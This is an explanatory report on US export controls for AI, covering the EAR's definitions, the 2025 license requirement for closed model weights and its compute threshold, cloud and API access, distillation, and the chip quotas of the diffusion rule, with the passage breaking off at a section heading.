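# US export controls on AI models and restrictions on Chinese models

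## What US export controls cover, and four ways to obtain an AI model's abilities

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country or reach certain foreign buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use items (those with both commercial and military uses). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to limit China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. In January 2025, it extended the EAR to AI models themselves for the first time, requiring a license to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad. BIS never enforced that requirement and formally repealed it in November 2026.

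Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, with or without the developer's consent. The distinction between closed-weight and open-weight models is very important in export law. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Other developers, including many of the leading Chinese companies, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

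### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR apply to commodities, software and "technology", which in the regulations means roughly the information necessary to develop, make or use an item. Part 734 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, contains the basic definitions:

- An *export* happens when an item leaves the United States, whether someone ships it, carries it or transmits it. Uploading a file to a server in Shanghai counts as much as shipping a crate there.
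- A *reexport* is the sending of an item from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Singapore resells American chips to a buyer in Vietnam.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. A data center in Malaysia that sells its servers to a neighbor makes one. So does a data center that keeps its servers and puts them to a different use.
- A *deemed export* happens inside the United States, when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company in California that teaches a visiting Chinese engineer a chip-making process has exported the process to China, though nothing has left the building.

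Under the EAR, storing unclassified technology or software on a foreign server is not an export if the file is encrypted end to end to a federal standard and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The EAR call these countries Country Group D:5, and they include China. Anyone who shares a password or decryption key knowing that it will release controlled technology needs the same authorization as for sending the technology itself. For example, keeping an encrypted copy of a model's weights on a server in Ireland may not be an export, but emailing someone the key could be.

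### When an export needs a license

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. With some exclusions, the EAR cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover many foreign-made goods. A foreign product with controlled American content falls under the EAR if that content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

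A product with no American parts can still be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule covers a foreign-made item if the item, the factory that made it, or an essential piece of that factory's equipment is the direct product of specified US technology or software. There are several of these rules, and most apply only to particular destinations, buyers or uses. Because the most advanced chip factories use American equipment, BIS can regulate the sale of a chip between two foreign companies even if the chip has never been in the United States.

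Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use. The classification is an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Its first digit gives a broad category, and its letter gives the type of item, with D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them are in 4A090. The short-lived code for model weights was 4E091, so BIS classed weights as technology, not software. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list is designated EAR99 and usually needs no license unless the destination, buyer or use is restricted.

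An American company that exports 3A090 chips to a German university faces no license requirement based on the destination. If the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the exporter needs a license, because BIS also considers where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This rule has applied to advanced chips since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS reminded exporters that the rule was still in force.

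The buyer could also be on the Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people. Exporters need a license to send them specified items, which in some cases means everything subject to the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended these restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on the list. Two months later it suspended that change until November 9, 2026, with the option to prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

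The way chips will be used can trigger a license requirement even when the buyer itself raises no concerns. Under a rule BIS issued in November 2026, for example, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a German-owned data center will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to a company headquartered in China. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately avoiding the facts is a weak defense.

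A license exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a license. Where no exception applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. That policy can matter more than the license requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one.

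### Why open weights are outside the EAR

Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines material as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, so an American developer needs no license to put a model's weights on an open download site, and a laboratory in Beijing can lawfully download them. The 2025 license requirement did not change this exclusion. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS described the new control as applying to the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models.

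The exclusion depends on what the owner does with the material, not on how capable or dangerous it is. Research results that scientists intend to publish are also outside the EAR, but they become subject to it once a company decides to keep them proprietary. A model's weights can therefore be subject to the EAR while a company keeps them private and stop being subject to it the day the company releases them. Partial releases are harder to classify, because weights that only approved researchers can download, or that come with a ban on redistribution, do not fit the definition well.

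There are two exceptions, for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready to run on a machine tool and produce a gun or its frame. The gun files are the closer parallel to model weights, which also do something as soon as a machine loads them. BIS made both exceptions by regulation and could presumably try to make a third for powerful open models, though it had not done so as of August 2026. A third exception might stop an American company from posting its next model, but copies of its earlier models would already be abroad.

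### Why remote use of a computer is not an export of the computer

In 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether renting out computing power over the internet counted as an export. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that it did not, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer. BIS added that if a customer abroad sends home the results of a computation, the provider is not the exporter of those results, and that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality.

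The opinion had limits. A provider that sends a customer nonpublic software or manuals may still be exporting them. Americans also need a license to provide any service, including computing, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. If a computer was exported on the condition that certain nationals not use it, that condition still applied when its new owner rented it out, at least if it was possible to tell which machine a customer was using.

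According to DeButts (2014), a lawyer's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued three opinions on cloud services. The one closest to AI models is the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned customers who run an application on the seller's server and never download it. BIS reasoned that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. API access fits this description, since users send prompts over the internet and receive answers while the model's weights stay on the server. However, BIS also wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", and a model's answer that spelled out a controlled manufacturing process might well qualify.

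These opinions are letters to individual companies about facts those companies described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Neither the 2009 nor the 2014 letter concerns an AI model. But BIS kept this position for nearly eighteen years, and an industry developed around it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that until November 2026 export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access in places where shipping the same machines would have required a license.

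BIS had begun to work around the gap before then. Under the January 2026 chip rule, as published in the Federal Register, a license for China required the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The November 2026 rule went further. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim was to align protections for remote access with the controls on physical shipment. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The rule attached the license requirement to the chips, based on what a data center will do with them, but still did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

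### Four ways to obtain a model's abilities

A company or government has four ways to obtain the abilities of an advanced AI model it did not build.

One way to obtain a model's abilities is to copy its weights, by agreement, by theft or, if the model is open, by downloading them. The copy has all the original's abilities and involves no training costs. Its holder can run it without the developer and modify it in any way, including by removing safeguards, and no one can recall it.

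One way to obtain a model's abilities is to use it through an API. The user receives the model's answers but not its weights, and the developer can monitor the user's activity and close the account. API access is enough for many purposes, such as writing code.

It can rent chips and train its own model. This takes data, a great deal of computing power and skilled people, and the result depends on how good those people are. It relies on the United States only for the hardware, which can stay in a third country the whole time.

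Finally, it can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, but it does need chips for training and access to the stronger model, usually through an API. How much of a model's ability distillation transfers is disputed.

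The table lists the four in order of how easily an export control reaches them.

| Way | What the user ends up with | What a control can attach to | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | The whole model, permanently | The file, whenever someone sends it abroad | Direct, unless the weights are public |
| Rent chips and train a model | A new model | The chips, through their end use | Indirect, and for rented chips mostly since November 2026 |
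| Use the model through an API | Answers, while access lasts | Little, since BIS sees no export of software | Weak, outside weapons-related uses |
| Train on another model's outputs | A new model that imitates the stronger one | Very little, since most outputs are ordinary text | Weakest |

The four ways are ordered by how clearly the law covers them, not by how well controls work in practice. Sending weights abroad is clearly an export, but licensing mainly restrains companies that intend to comply, and a thief could fit the whole model on a few hard drives. Chips are bulky, easy to count and made by a handful of manufacturers, which helps explain why BIS has put most of its effort into controlling them, even though the law covers rented chips only indirectly.

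Distillation is at the bottom for two reasons. First, the EAR covers information only if it meets the regulatory definition of "technology," and most of what a chatbot writes, such as a summary of a novel or a solved algebra problem, does not. Second, a customer collecting training data can look much like any other heavy user, so even if a rule banned distillation, someone would still have to tell the two apart.

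### Outbound and inbound rules

The controls described so far are outbound, meaning they are meant to keep American technology from China. The EAR are of little use for an inbound rule, which would keep Chinese models out of American systems. An American hospital that downloads a Chinese open-weight model exports nothing and needs no license from BIS, so a restriction on its choice of model has to rest on some other law. US law divides arms controls the same way, with the State Department controlling exports and the Attorney General controlling permanent imports through a separate list.

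The arguments for the two kinds of rule also differ: outbound rules are meant to limit what China gains from American technology, while inbound rules are usually meant to protect American users from Chinese models that might send their data to servers in China or contain hidden flaws. Evidence that Chinese companies copy American models is directly relevant to outbound rules. It is less obviously relevant to inbound rules, because removing a Chinese model from an American office does not undo any copying.

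Export controls and restrictions on Chinese models overlap in a few places. An engineer who pastes controlled technical data into a chatbot with servers in China has exported technology from the United States. BIS has also proposed using imports as leverage. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists import restrictions, aimed at countries rather than AI models, among the possible consequences for tolerating evasion.

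### Main dates, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips for China and on the computers that contain them.
- **November 17, 2023:** A revision takes effect that, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explains, covers more countries and adds the headquarters test.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, with worldwide chip licensing and the first control on model weights. Companies have until May 15 to comply, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress.
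- **May 13, 2025:** Two days before that deadline, BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and will not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS publishes its move to case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China and Macau.
- **November 19, 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect. It repeals most of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

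## The 2025 license requirement for AI model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, added model weights to the Commerce Control List, the catalog of items controlled under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The new entry, ECCN 4E091, required a license to export the weights of a closed-weight model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, whatever the destination. The rule also set up country tiers and quotas for chips.

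No exporter ever had to follow the license requirement because, shortly before the compliance date, BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) records 67 public comments on the rule and its listing under "Rescinding" in the 2025 regulatory agenda. The text still stayed in the regulations for some time, and the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* included the one license exception for weights as late as August 7, 2026.

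### Why BIS controlled weights

BIS required a license for model weights because they are the part of a model that a rival cannot easily get. Developers often publish the architecture of their models, and outsiders can work out much of the rest. But without trained weights a model produces meaningless output, and training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Chip controls already made those chips hard for China to buy, but a stolen or resold copy of an American model would have given it a way around those controls.

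The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also worried that people who obtained a model's weights could misuse them. Developers build in safeguards so that, for example, a chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, but someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. BIS cited a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could also support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Because weights are easy to copy, a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all the model's capabilities.

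BIS made the requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and it expected them to get weights the same way. Weights are also easier to move, since anyone can send them across the world in moments. But American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so BIS made an exception to the license requirement for recipients it trusted.

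### Counting the training operations

An exporter would first have added up the operations used to train the model. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

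The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and cleaning the data. BIS illustrated it with a network of a single layer, in which each of *I* inputs connects to each of *O* outputs. The layer has *N = I × O* weights. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which comes to 2*N* operations. It then works backward through the layer to find out how each weight should change, which takes another 4*N*. That makes 6*N* operations for each piece of data, and for *D* pieces:

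**training compute = 6 × N × D**

For a language model, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or short chunks of text, that the model learns from. If the model uses only part of its network for each token, *N* is the number of parameters active at one time.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

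6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or one thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and the same formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold. To reach 10^26 with a model of that size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Both models are open-weight and would have been exempt anyway, but they give an idea of the scale.

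The formula alone would have left a loophole, because a developer could give a much smaller model many of a large model's abilities by training it on data the large model generated. BIS therefore required exporters to also count the operations spent generating the data if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. If the weights of the model that generated the data were unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations spent training that model too.

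Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, and 20% of that training uses unpublished text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model counts as having used more than 2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. If the text had accounted for 8% of the training, the count would have stayed at 5 × 10^24.

This provision came closer than any other part of the rule to covering distillation. In principle, it would have controlled the weights of a model that a company trained on the answers of a leading American model. But it did not stop anyone from collecting those answers. It applied only when the company exported the new model, it relied on the company to report where its data came from, and it did not apply if the company published the weights.

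### Comparing a closed model with the best open one

A model over the threshold was still exempt if its weights were public, under the general exclusion for published technology. BIS also exempted some closed models that were weaker than ones anyone could download for free, on the grounds that nobody would have a reason to steal them.

In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described this exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The regulation contains a different test, which compares operations instead of abilities:

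1. Find the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do).
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods.
3. If the closed model used fewer operations than that, its weights are exempt.

In effect, the threshold was the higher of 10^26 operations and the number from step 2. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption probably made no difference at first.

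Few exporters could have made the estimate in step 2 themselves. They could rely on guidance from BIS, or on any technical opinions that the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy published. Otherwise, they could ask BIS to classify the model. To give companies some certainty, BIS wrote that the number should not fall as training methods improved.

### Further training of an open model

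Many companies download an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. BIS did not want to control all of these models, so it exempted models derived from published ones unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

For example, a company might start with an open model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. If it adds 2.2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but the new model is exempt because the addition is under the limit. If it adds 3 × 10^25 and keeps the weights private, it needs a license to export them. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, a company would have had to add about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, more than Meta used to train the original, before the control applied.

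This part of the rule was drafted carelessly. The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation gives it as 2.5 × 10^25. The regulation's figure has legal force and makes more sense, since it is exactly 25% of 10^26. The 25% refers to operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number, so it is not entirely clear what an exporter should take 25% of.

### Who could receive the weights

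If the model was controlled, the next step was to look at the recipient. The only license exception for 4E091 was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. An exporter could use it if three conditions held:

- The recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed places, among them Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Poland, Israel and India were not on the list.
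- The recipient was not located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met specified security standards.

BIS added in the preamble that a company could not use AIA if its ultimate parent was outside the listed places, so a German company with a Chinese ultimate parent would not have qualified.

The security standards required the facility to follow the federal government's rules for highly sensitive cloud systems and to have an outside assessor certify its compliance every year. The server area could not have windows, and the facility needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country could not have unescorted access.

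Other standards required the facility to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. Any connection fast enough to extract all the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second, so almost any ordinary network connection would have fallen under this requirement. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet these standards.

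When AIA did not apply, the exporter had to request a license, and the regulation and its preamble describe the review policy differently. Under the regulation, BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed places. One passage of the preamble bases the policy on destination instead, with a presumption of approval for the listed places and of denial for all others. Another passage describes a presumption of denial for every application. Law firms' summaries from the time also differed. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained the policy by headquarters, while another firm's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explained it by destination.

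The table shows where the choice matters, using a German and a Brazilian company.

| Recipient | License Exception AIA | Review by headquarters (regulation) | Review by destination (preamble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company, in Germany | Yes, if the facility is secure | No presumption stated | Approval |
| German company's site in Brazil | Yes, if the facility is secure | No presumption stated | Denial |
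| German company's site in China | No | No presumption stated | Denial |
| Brazilian company's site in Germany | No | Denial | Approval |
| Brazilian company, in Brazil | No | Denial | Denial |

Unlike the preamble, the regulation has legal force. But BIS is very unlikely to have meant to treat a data center in Shanghai more leniently than one in Munich because of who owned it, and the agency would probably have had to correct the text before anyone could rely on it.

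### Weights made abroad, and cloud companies

A control on American weights alone would have encouraged companies to train their models elsewhere. BIS addressed this with a foreign direct product rule for weights, in section 734.9(l) of the EAR. The rule treated a data center as a factory, its chips and servers as major components, and the weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items, any 4E091 weights produced there were subject to the EAR too. BIS believed that no one could train a model above the threshold without such chips, so it expected the rule to cover nearly every large closed model in the world.

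A French company that trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips could have used it at home without a license, because using a model is not an export. It would have needed a US license to give the weights to a customer in India, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips afterward would not have removed this requirement, since BIS specified that further training did not change the model's status.

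On paper, the rule applied equally to Chinese developers. A company in Beijing with a large closed model trained on controlled chips would have needed a US license to copy the model's weights to a data center in Singapore, though it is hard to see how BIS would have learned of the transfer.

American cloud companies presented a different problem because BIS has long held that renting out computers is not an export. A Brazilian company's subsidiary in California could therefore rent American chips, train a model above the threshold and take possession of the weights without anything leaving the country. The export would happen later, when the subsidiary sent the weights to its parent.

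BIS dealt with this in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs, or red flags, that exporters should not ignore. Red Flag 28 applied when a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed places. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. The red flag did not prohibit the training, but if the customer then exported the weights without a license, BIS might treat the provider as having aided and abetted the violation.

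### What the control left out

The diffusion rule's largest omission was API access. It placed no new restrictions on this access, so users in any country, including China, could keep using models above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this deliberately, because it wanted people around the world to benefit from the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places, where the developer's safeguards would still work. BIS also left companies free to rent out chips for running models, and wrote in its conditions for approved data centers that it would change this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

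This choice fits the aim of preventing the permanent loss of a model better than the aim of denying rivals its abilities. A user with API access has many of those abilities while the account stays open, and can collect the model's answers for distillation.

BIS also exempted most employees by waiving the license requirement for deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places. A Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could work with the weights without a license. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and requiring a license for each of them would have put a heavy burden on the laboratories that BIS wanted to protect. Because of the waiver, the control offered no protection against a trusted employee who decided to copy the weights.

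4E091 also set no security standards for weights kept in the United States. The windowless rooms and guard patrols were conditions for using a license exception. A developer that kept its only copy on a poorly protected server in California exported nothing, so the control did not require it to do anything.

### How many models it would cover now

When BIS published the rule, the threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the training compute of the largest models that outsiders knew about. *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, had projected that the top models would pass the threshold in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model estimated to have passed it. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3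 in February 2025, a month after the rule came out.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above the threshold would grow quickly, to about 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The figure for 2027 could be as low as 10 if investment stalled or as high as 80 if it boomed. The latest data suggest that growth has continued. *Frontier training compute*, a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database, shows that the largest training runs were still growing exponentially in August 2026.

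If the projection is about right, the threshold would now cover about 30 models, minus those with public weights. Exporters would have had to classify a larger number of files, because Epoch counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, while the rule would have required classifying each version. Far fewer companies would be affected, since few can afford training runs this large. They would have needed a license or an exception only to put a copy of the weights in a foreign data center or give one to a foreign customer.

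Outsiders would have trouble checking how much compute was used to train a model, because developers often do not disclose it. When they don't, Epoch AI has to estimate it from the model's benchmark results. The developer knows the true number, so a licensing system based on compute depends on honest reporting.

### Objections to the threshold

Critics of compute thresholds point out that the amount of computation is not what makes a model dangerous. BIS's own preamble, for example, illustrates the danger of chemical and biological weapons with a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a specialized model can be far smaller than a general chatbot, and would probably have been well below the 10^26 threshold. Training compute also does not measure how well a company trained its model, or how much better the model performs with more time to work on a problem.

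BIS defended compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, relying on research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute perform better. Epoch AI also considers compute a useful indicator because it correlates with benchmark results. Compute is also practical to use because developers budget for it before training, so they know in advance whether they will need a license. Anyone measuring a model's abilities has to wait until the model exists and then choose the right tests. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

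The defense works for general-purpose models, which were BIS's main concern. It is weaker for comparisons between architectures or years, since the research BIS cited holds the architecture fixed. Missing a dangerous model is also a more serious error than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model has to fill out some paperwork or go without a sale, but nothing else in 4E091 would have allowed BIS to control a dangerous model that the threshold missed.

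A related objection is that training is becoming more efficient. Developers will eventually need only a tenth as much compute to match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025, and their models will fall under the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 drew attention partly because it performed so well with so little compute. BIS acknowledged that unpublished algorithmic advances let closed-model developers get more out of the same resources.

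The usual reply is that the leading companies use efficiency gains to train better models, with more compute than before, rather than to train the same model more cheaply. The strongest models therefore stay above the threshold. BIS was concerned only with those models, since it expected foreign suppliers to offer less capable ones. On this view, it matters little that models below the threshold gain older abilities.

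But the reply creates another difficulty. In its main projection, Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would limit the number of controlled models, but it would also exempt models with abilities that BIS considered dangerous in 2025, and improvements in efficiency would add more such models every year. No single threshold solves both problems, so a regulator has to decide whether it is protecting a lead over rivals, which calls for raising the threshold, or keeping certain abilities out of the wrong hands, which calls for lowering it. BIS gave both as reasons for the control.

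A more political objection is that the exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one would have let Chinese companies influence American export controls. A strong enough open release from DeepSeek or one of its competitors could have freed American models from the license requirement. In January 2025 BIS judged that closed models were ahead, and that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". In its summary of the rule, the law firm King & Spalding also described closed models as historically more advanced, but cited a November 2024 *Time* article on signs that the gap might be shrinking.

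BIS would answer that the exemption was supposed to work this way. Once anyone can download a Chinese model for free, requiring a license for a weaker American one would lose the American company business without protecting anything. This argument seems right but limited, and it would apply equally if the open model came from Meta.

The actual test, however, would often have failed to produce that result. It compared operations, so a Chinese release would have loosened the American control less if the model had been trained more efficiently. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as any in the world, along with its methods, and had needed only 5 × 10^25 operations to train it, anyone could have matched the model with that much compute. The number in step 2 of the test would then have been at most 5 × 10^25, and the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. An American closed model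 trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a license, even if it was clearly worse than the free Chinese one. If the Chinese company had instead needed 4 × 10^26 operations, and no published method was more efficient, the American model would have been exempt.

BIS could have avoided this by comparing benchmark scores directly, which exporters would have needed anyway to identify the best open model. But a developer would then not have known whether its model needed a license until it had finished training and testing it.

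## Controls on chips and rented computing, and the repeal of the 2025 rule

The diffusion rule covered model weights, but the larger part of it dealt with chips. Before 2025, an exporter needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries, but could ship them to India, Brazil and most of Europe without one. The rule extended the license requirement to every country, then relaxed it by different amounts for different buyers.

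The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for every chip in an order or a data center. BIS used it for its quotas and later for its limit on rented computing.

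### Three groups of countries

The first group was the United States and 18 close partners, the same places whose companies could receive model weights without a license. Buyers there faced no quota. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain transactions had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the group or rent them over the internet to users outside it. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment.

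China, the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and Macau made up the last group. Little changed for them, since exporters already needed a license and BIS already refused most applications.

All other countries were in the middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says the group had more than 120 countries. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its quota by signing a security agreement with the United States.

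Small orders did not count against the quota. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, under a license exception called Low Processing Performance. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes conditions meant to stop middlemen from pooling many small orders. The exporter could not sell through a distributor, and neither the company that would own the chips nor its ultimate parent could have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

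| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly small orders, per buyer (2025 rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Certification to BIS before shipment (2025 rule) | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Quota for a middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 (2025 rule) | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Computing rented to Chinese customers (2026 rule) | 12 million | 758 |

### Approved data centers

A company that wanted to build a large data center in a middle-group country could ask BIS to approve it as a validated end user, a buyer vetted in advance that can receive chips without a separate license for each order. BIS had created a version of this status for data centers in 2024, before the diffusion rule, and its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes that version as a way to get chips and other necessary equipment to trusted operators.

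The diffusion rule divided this authorization into two. Companies headquartered in the first group could apply for a "universal" version, which let them build in most of the world on a single approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in first-group countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies based in the middle group could apply for a "national" version, which required a separate application for each country and allowed up to about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027.

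Both versions came with security conditions, and BIS also drew on these for its building and network standards for stored weights. The regulations restricted who could work with the equipment. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade rules, the restricted personnel included anyone working for a company on the Entity List or under US sanctions, anyone employed by the government of Macau or of a D:5 country, and anyone who presented a high risk of helping to divert chips to those places. A universal validated end user also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not previously reported.

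### The case against the quotas, and the replies

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it. It argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers, and that American chip makers had taken the lead by competing for foreign customers. Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, warned that Chinese competitors would take over much of the market. Microsoft objected mainly to the limits on quantity. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Israel would hesitate to depend on American suppliers if Washington could cap their purchases, and would look to China instead.

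The European Commission said the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 member states were in the first group. Goods normally move freely inside the EU's single market, but under the rule a company in Berlin could have needed American permission to send its servers to Warsaw.

The rule's defenders replied that the quotas would not constrain most buyers, since 1,700 chips a year is more than almost any university or ordinary business needs. They thought the quotas would mainly affect very large data centers, whose operators could apply for validated status. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule and asked BIS in April 2025 to reduce the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a license. Chinese companies had been obtaining chips through third countries, and a control on China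 alone did little to stop the intermediaries.

The defenders also doubted that China could supply the customers America turned away. The Trump administration, though otherwise hostile to the rule, gave this view some support. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most would stay in China. A middle-group country that hit its quota in 2025 would therefore have had trouble finding another supplier. But Smith's argument was about companies choosing where to build data centers for the next twenty years, and such a company has reason to care about supply in 2030 as well.

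The replies were least convincing on the treatment of allies. Poland is in NATO and applies the same EU export rules as Germany, so it could reasonably ask what risk justified treating the two differently. More agreements between governments might have dealt with this complaint, but BIS stopped work on the rule before that could be tested.

### What BIS did instead, May 2025 to August 2026

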